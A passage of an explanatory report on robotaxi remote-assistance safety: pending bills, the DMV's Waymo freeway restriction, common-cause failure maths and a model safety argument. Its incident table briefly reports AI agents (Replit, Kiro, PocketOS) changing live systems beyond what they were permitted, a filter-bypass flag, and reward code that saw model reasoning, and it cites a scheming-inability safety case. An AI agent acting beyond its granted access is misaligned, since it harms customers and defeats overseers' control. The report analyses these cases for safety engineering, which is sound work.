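| AV Safety Data Act, which Markey introduced in January 2026 | Make companies report miles travelled, unplanned stops and injuries |
| AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which Representative Kevin Mullin introduced in July 2026 | Set national standards to stop robotaxis from hindering emergency crews |
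| NHTSA rules in development | Set safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road |
| Draft House bill by Representatives Latta and Dingell | Stop states from regulating vehicles whose makers have a safety case on file with NHTSA |

Senator Markey's office (2026) wants companies to report mileage alongside stops, so that outsiders can compare rates instead of raw counts. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reports that San Francisco's leaders support the emergency-response bill. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes rules about the vehicle's behaviour, which could cover a car that passes a school bus but not the assistant who misdirected it.

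The draft House bill would make safety cases far more important, because filing one would free a company from many state rules. Smart Cities Dive reports that states might keep some control over vehicles already in use. Because a company could file a weak safety case, the bill would protect the public only if NHTSA had the staff and authority to examine the case, including its claims about operations, and to reject it. Otherwise a state could lose rules like California's on training and emergency calls without anyone having checked the safety case that replaced them.

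Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### Waymo's freeway restriction, November 2026

Regulators can restrict a service after approving it. Until 2026, the only penalties the California DMV could impose on a dangerous autonomous-vehicle service were suspending or revoking its permit. So in August 2023, after a series of incidents involving Cruise, it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet. Its 2026 rules let it order such a cut, restrict hours, places, road types and weather, or require a person in the car.

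The California DMV used this power against Waymo on 11 November 2026. A few days earlier, three of the company's cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On Interstate 280, another appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which police cars slow or hold back the traffic behind them. The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard" to the public (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Its order covers both Waymo's commercial permit and its driverless testing permit (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026).

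KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that similar incidents on 18 May had already led to restrictions and to corrective action by Waymo. In *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), Waymo says that nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and that no car hit anything. But a car that enters a closed lane where people are working is dangerous even if it hits no one, and the DMV acted without waiting for an injury.

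Under the restriction, Waymo can keep serving city streets, but it cannot return to California's freeways until it shows the DMV that its corrective action works. According to Paoletto, it must prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. In the meantime, it will keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. Potter adds in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets, where the restriction does not apply.

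The DMV's stated reasons concern what the cars did and give no indication that a remote assistant took part, so these incidents are not evidence of a failure by operating staff. The driving software or its maps could be the only cause. Waymo should be able to tell from its logs whether any of the cars requested help before entering the closure. If one did, Waymo would have to fix the software and also show that its assistants can recognise a closed road from the pictures the car sends them.

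## What the cases share, where they differ, and how to write them into a safety argument

In most of these incidents, the operating company had evidence for a claim close to the one it relied on. Waymo knew that its assistants usually answered within seconds, but did not know whether they could do so in a blackout. Anthropic had test scores for its models, but not for the models as its servers were running them. The table gives the assumption that failed in each case and a measurement that could have exposed it.

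| Case | Who or what failed | Effect | Who was exposed | Assumption that failed | Revealing measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Safety driver, with Volvo's braking system off | Missing help | People near one car | The driver catches what the software misses | Share of the time drivers watch the road |
| Cruise, 2023 | Incident-response team | Damaged evidence | Regulators and people near the fleet | Staff pass on bad news | Draft report compared with the full video |
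| OpenAI's GPT-4o, 2025 | Release decision | Harmful input | ChatGPT's users | Answers that users like are good for them | Sycophancy test before launch |
| xAI's Grok, 2025 | Prompt changes and old code | Harmful input | Readers on X | The model receives only reviewed instructions | Full input compared with the approved text |
| Replit, 2025 | Shared database | Harmful input | One customer | Testing cannot touch live data | Attempted change with the agent's credentials |
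| Anthropic's servers, 2025 | Routing and sampling code | Harmful input | Many users | Users get the model that passed the tests | Token comparison through the customer's route |
| Amazon's Kiro, 2025 | Broad permissions, no second approver | Harmful input | One service in one region | A colleague approves each change | Attempted change without approval |
| Waymo, San Francisco, 2025 | Overloaded assistants and hotline | Missing help | Hundreds of cars | Cars need help at different times | Simulated surge |
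| Tesla, 2025–26 | Remote drivers | Harmful input | People near one car | A slow car under human control avoids fixed objects | Contacts per remote session |
| Waymo, Austin school bus, 2026 | Remote assistant | Harmful input | People near one car | The car rejects wrong answers | Replays with false answers about signals |
| OpenAI, Tumbler Ridge | Decision not to tell the police | Missing help | People in one town | Only imminent threats need a referral | Blind second review of banned accounts |
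| Waymo, Austin shooting and Dallas, 2026 | Slow clearance of stopped cars | Missing help | Emergency crews on a few streets | Reaching a person clears the road | Time from first contact until the car has gone |
| Apollo Go, Wuhan, 2026 | Unexplained system failure | Missing help | About 100 cars | Cars can leave traffic unaided | Where cars stop when engineers cut the link |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Three product changes | Harmful input | The program's users | Short tests represent long sessions | Tests on resumed sessions and whole prompts |
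| PocketOS, 2026 | Overpowered token | Harmful input | One company and its customers | The agent stays in the rehearsal system | List of actions each reachable token allows |
| Anthropic's filters, to 2026 | Flag that bypassed them | Missing help | Anyone a misuser could harm | Filters screen all traffic | Harmless trigger sent through every class of traffic |
| Anthropic's training, to 2026 | Reward code that saw reasoning | Damaged evidence | Anyone relying on that reasoning | Training does not reward the reasoning | Reward recalculated after changing the reasoning |

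The measurements in the last column look obvious in hindsight, but before the incident each company would have had to pick the right one from hundreds of others. Still, many would have been easy to make. Uber already had a camera on every driver, and a Replit engineer could have attempted a harmless change to live data in minutes.

Complaints from outsiders were an earlier sign of trouble than ordinary monitoring, both during Anthropic's server faults and during the San Francisco blackout. Anthropic admitted that its faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

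### Harmful inputs, missing help and damaged evidence

The assistant's wrong answer in Austin endangered people around one bus, while an overloaded centre or a bad release affects many people at once. An average failure rate does not show this difference. Suppose a fleet has 500 breakdowns a year that each need a tow truck. If they are spread evenly, there are fewer than two a day, and a small crew can handle them. If all 500 happen in one evening, most of the cars will block traffic for hours, although the yearly total is the same.

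Remedies for harmful inputs can make the problem of missing help worse. If Waymo required a second assistant to confirm that a bus was not signalling, it would probably get fewer wrong answers, but each extra check would occupy an assistant whom another car might need. If a fifth of all requests needed two people, the centre's workload would rise by 20%. That may be manageable on an ordinary day, but in a blackout the queue would grow faster. Letting cars cross junctions without confirmation when the traffic lights are out shortens the queue but removes a check. A company therefore needs to test each remedy against both kinds of failure.

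Damaged evidence can do harm for longer than a crash, because a missing fact usually doesn't prompt questions the way a crash does. Cruise's incomplete report left regulators less able to judge whether the cars should stay on the road, though the report itself injured nobody. Tesla's remote driving involved both direct harm and poor evidence, because for months the public crash data did not show that a person had been driving.

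### Safeguards that fail together

Safety arguments usually rely on several safeguards, because any one of them can fail. If a remote assistant and the car's own check each fail once in 100 uses, and their failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 uses (0.01 × 0.01). In lecture notes on risk analysis, Zio (2025) warns that ignoring dependence between failures leads people to grossly underestimate risk.

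Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* distinguishes the root cause, which explains why one item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why the same cause affected the others. For example, if two pressure sensors measure a pipe through the same small opening, both fail when solids plug that opening. The plug is the root cause and the shared opening is the coupling factor. At a remote-assistance centre, glare might be the root cause, and the coupling factor would be that the assistant and the ADS depend on the same cameras. Rausand also lists shared staff, procedures, software and location as coupling factors.

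The beta-factor method puts a number on this dependence. It divides an item's failure rate, λ, into an independent part, λ_I, and a part with a shared cause, λ_C:

λ = λ_I + λ_C  and  β = λ_C / λ

So β is the fraction of an item's failures that have a shared cause. If two similar safeguards each fail with probability *q*, the probability that both fail is roughly

β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

With *q* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability of a joint failure is 0.001 + 0.00008, or about once in 1,000 uses. A shared cause behind a tenth of the failures makes a joint failure about ten times as likely as it would be if all the failures were independent.

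A third safeguard of the same kind hardly helps. Three independent safeguards would fail together once in a million uses, but with β = 0.1, shared causes still disable all three about once in 1,000 uses. Waymo has four remote centres, and McNamara told Senator Markey that if one goes down, its work moves to the others. This protects well against a fire in one building, but much less against a surge, because all four centres serve the same cars. It also does much less against a confusing question that would mislead an assistant at any of the centres.

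Engineers can estimate β from failure records, expert judgement or a checklist. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions on matters such as physical separation, training and safety culture. According to Rausand, the checklist gives values between 0.01 and 0.1 for sensors. Those values are probably too low for an assistant and a car that share a picture. In the earlier invented example about school buses, the car failed to block eight out of ten wrong answers, which corresponds to a β of 0.8. At that value, two safeguards that each fail once in 100 uses would fail together about once in 125. In Tempe, where three safeguards all depended on one driver's attention, β was close to 1.

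The method is crude because it assumes that the safeguards are alike and that a shared cause disables all of them, so it cannot represent a blackout that strands only some cars. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts it to software in digital control systems, but an assistant and a program are even less alike than two programs. A company would learn more by measuring the dependence directly, with replays in which the car receives false answers.

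When engineers know of a shared cause, they can add it to the fault tree as a separate event and use β only for the causes they cannot list. IAEA guidance for nuclear plants likewise uses common-cause events for dependencies that the rest of the model leaves out. A power cut should be one of these separate events. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the San Francisco blackout knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals. Waymo attributed that evening's delays to slow answers to requests rather than lost connections, but a longer outage could increase requests while preventing some from reaching anyone.

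The trouble in San Francisco was partly a cascade, in which one overloaded part of a system passes its load to the next. Cars waiting for assistants blocked emergency crews, and dispatchers then had to call a hotline slowed by the same surge in requests. Separate hotline staff would keep the surge from slowing the hotline, though a blackout would still trigger the cars' requests for help.

### A model argument for a remote-assistance centre

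This example uses an imaginary centre that supports 500 robotaxis. The top claim in its safety argument is that remote assistance leaves the service acceptably safe for riders and everyone else on the road. The claim applies only in one named city, with no more than 500 cars and with the current driving software and assistants' screens. The thresholds in the table are invented, and a real company would have to justify its own.

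| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main defeater | Threshold for a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct advice:** assistants answer at least 999 in 1,000 safety questions correctly, and cars reject most of the errors. | Weekly audit of 1,000 random answers; replays with false answers | The assistant and the car misread the same poor picture. | Four errors in one audit, or one accepted error about a signal |
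| **Timely advice:** 99% of requests get an answer within 30 seconds, even in the largest surge the company plans for. | Response logs; unannounced drills with simulated requests | One event makes many cars ask at once and also removes staff or connections. | More than 1% of answers late in any hour, or demand above 80% of the rate handled in drills |
| **Safe behaviour without advice:** if no answer comes, the car endangers nobody and does not obstruct emergency crews. | Track tests with the link cut, including roads without a shoulder and a dummy under the car | The car asked because it could not manage the situation alone. | One obstructed emergency vehicle, or one movement after hitting a person before anyone has checked |
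| **Honest reporting:** reports contain every important fact about the assistants' part in an incident. | Outside audit of reports against recordings; drills with a planted fact | The people or equipment that should report an incident are also involved in it. | One important fact missing from a report |

The limits in the top claim are part of the argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument that an AI model is incapable of scheming. The paper recommends that an AI safety case state the conditions under which it stops being valid and the events that require a new assessment. Without these, even a good safety case "degrades silently" as the system changes. In this example, adding a 501st car or redesigning the assistants' screen would require a review, even if nothing had gone wrong.

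**Correct advice.** A threshold of four errors balances false alarms against missed problems. If assistants err once in 1,000 answers, an audit will find four or more errors in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If the error rate rises to five in 1,000, the chance of reaching the threshold is about 73% in one audit and about 93% in at least one of two. With a threshold of two errors, the company would notice the rise sooner but would hold an unnecessary review about every four weeks.

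The audit also has to check how the car interpreted the answer. *When Stopping Fails* argues that guidance must be in a form that a vehicle can interpret safely and unambiguously. The assistant's "No" in Austin was ambiguous because it had two possible meanings.

**Timely advice.** McNamara wrote that Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to make sure it has enough staff, which helps predict ordinary demand. Waymo also told California's regulator that more than 100 specialists are available around the clock for its most serious incidents. Neither fact shows how many requests a minute the company can handle, so the model argument requires drills.

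**Safe behaviour without advice.** SAE's standard J3016 defines remote assistance as help for an automated driving system that has met "a situation it cannot manage". *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that such a situation could involve unreasonable risk. If so, a company cannot assume a car is safe while it waits for help. Not every request fits this definition, because Waymo's cars sometimes ask for help even when they can confidently proceed. A company should therefore test its cars in scenes where they really were stuck.

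Collisions need particular care. According to McNamara, Waymo designs its system to alert staff about 100 milliseconds after a collision, and its cars to pull over whether or not staff confirm. Cruise's car dragged a woman during a pull-over that began before anyone could respond. Waymo may make an exception when a car hits a pedestrian. The NTSB found that a Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica stopped in its lane and moved to the kerb later, on an assistant's directions. One crash is too little evidence to establish such an exception, especially since the child was able to walk away from the car. A test with a dummy under the bumper would be more informative.

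The other three sub-claims depend on **honest reporting**, because a threshold cannot trigger a review if nobody records the event. Aurora forbids retaliation against employees who report safety concerns, which should make them more willing to admit mistakes. Waymo immediately decertifies an assistant for a mistake, which may have the opposite effect.

Equipment can also leave gaps in crash data. In a letter about Tesla's driver-assistance system, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked if NHTSA had evaluated whether automated data collection misses crashes when a car has no connection or the crash damages its communications. A robotaxi centre could miss crashes for the same reasons, and those crashes might be among the worst. An auditor should therefore also check police and insurance records, which do not depend on the car's connection.

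*Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) lists five steps that remote help depends on. The car must recognise an unusual situation and reduce the risk, then reach the centre over a reliable link. A skilled assistant must be free, must understand the scene, and must have the authority to act or pass the problem to someone who does. The model argument does not cover whether the car recognises that it needs help. A car that confidently misreads a bus sends no request, so the centre's logs contain no record of the error to audit. The centre's argument therefore has to state the assumption that the car will recognise when it needs help, and the argument for the driving software has to support that assumption.

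Each threshold also needs an action and someone with the authority to take it. Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep operating when it has proof that its cars are breaking road rules. The company should settle this before an incident, when it isn't under pressure from angry customers or lost fares. In the model centre, four audit errors might lead to retraining within a week, while the duty manager would have the authority to stop new rides at once if demand exceeded the tested rate.

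*In-use safety monitoring requirements for remote operation of automated vehicles* (Forrest, Head and colleagues, 2022) derives its monitoring measures from the ways remote driving can fail and the causes of each failure. A company that works in this order is less likely to monitor only what its software already records. But a company that sets its own thresholds can still set lenient ones. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the San Francisco blackout showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Insurance Journal, 2025). A regulator could require companies to publish their thresholds and report each time they cross one.

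### Whether human help prevents more harm than it causes

One objection is that this approach concentrates on the harm people do and neglects the harm they prevent. A company could eliminate its assistants' wrong answers by closing the centre, but some of its cars would then sit in traffic until a crew arrived. Ma and colleagues expect remote help to be an important layer of safety in emergencies. In Santa Monica, the assistant who moved the car had first called 911.

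The objection is correct, but how much the assistants help depends on what the cars would do without them. Suppose cars send 100,000 requests. If nobody answers, the cars wait in traffic and other vehicles crash into ten of them. With assistants, the cars leave sooner and only one such crash happens, but wrong answers cause two others, for a total of three. Now suppose the cars can pull over by themselves, so that only two crashes happen without help. If three still happen with help, the assistants have made the service slightly worse.

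Help could also be beneficial overall and still do more harm than good next to school buses. A car stopped on a fast road may need an answer urgently, but a car waiting behind a school bus usually delays other drivers by only a minute or so. A company should therefore calculate the benefit separately for each kind of request, weigh crashes by their severity, and have the car wait where waiting is safer.

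Waymo says that, over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. That figure reflects both the crashes its assistants prevented and any they caused, so it is relevant to whether the whole service is safe. It doesn't show how much the assistants contributed, because it doesn't compare the cars with the same cars working unaided. It also leaves out harm that doesn't involve a crash. For example, SFMTA cited three events during the San Francisco blackout in which robotaxis directly affected the fire department's response.

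Waymo could make the missing comparison from its own logs. Engineers could take requests that an assistant answered, simulate what each car would have done without an answer, and compare the results. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that none of the seven companies would disclose how often its assistants step in, so outsiders can't begin such a comparison.

### Whether the argument becomes too large to check

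For a fleet of at most 300 cars, Ma and colleagues identified 20 hazards and more than 60 remedies in remote operations alone. An argument with a claim for each hazard and remedy could be so long that a reviewer would miss a false assumption, and managers might mistake its length for thoroughness. Shared causes add to the problem because any two safeguards might fail together, and ten safeguards form 45 pairs.

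Engineers can reduce that work by looking for coupling factors instead of examining every pair. They can list which safeguards use the same data link, power supply, camera picture, team or manager. Five short lists are easier to check than 45 pairs, and they reveal causes that would disable three or more safeguards.

Koopman says that every role has safety responsibilities, including the person on standby, who must be available and unimpaired. That is a good reason to consider every role when searching for hazards, but the safety argument needs to include a role only if a failure in that role would make one of the argument's claims less credible. For example, Waymo's assistants sometimes check whether a car is clean, and a safety argument can leave out most mistakes in that task.

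Dividing the argument into parts also helps. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes arguments about the product, the process behind it, compliance with standards and laws, the context, and the soundness of the argumentation itself. A training specialist could then check the process argument without having to assess track tests. But each specialist may accept an assumption that belongs to someone else's part, as MISRA warned, so one reviewer has to check the assumptions that connect the parts.

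Companies could also share the work of finding hazards. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) proposes a database of generic hazards for centres that operate ships remotely. Its categories include faulty displays, people who misread data, and equipment that works as designed but gives people inadequate information, such as a warning based on old data. Engineers who find a hazard at one centre could add it to the database for others to use.

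A similar database for robotaxis would save each company from discovering the same hazards through its own incidents. But companies should not also copy one another's evidence. An assistant with live video and one with a three-second clip can both misread a scene, but a low error rate for the first is little evidence of a low error rate for the second.
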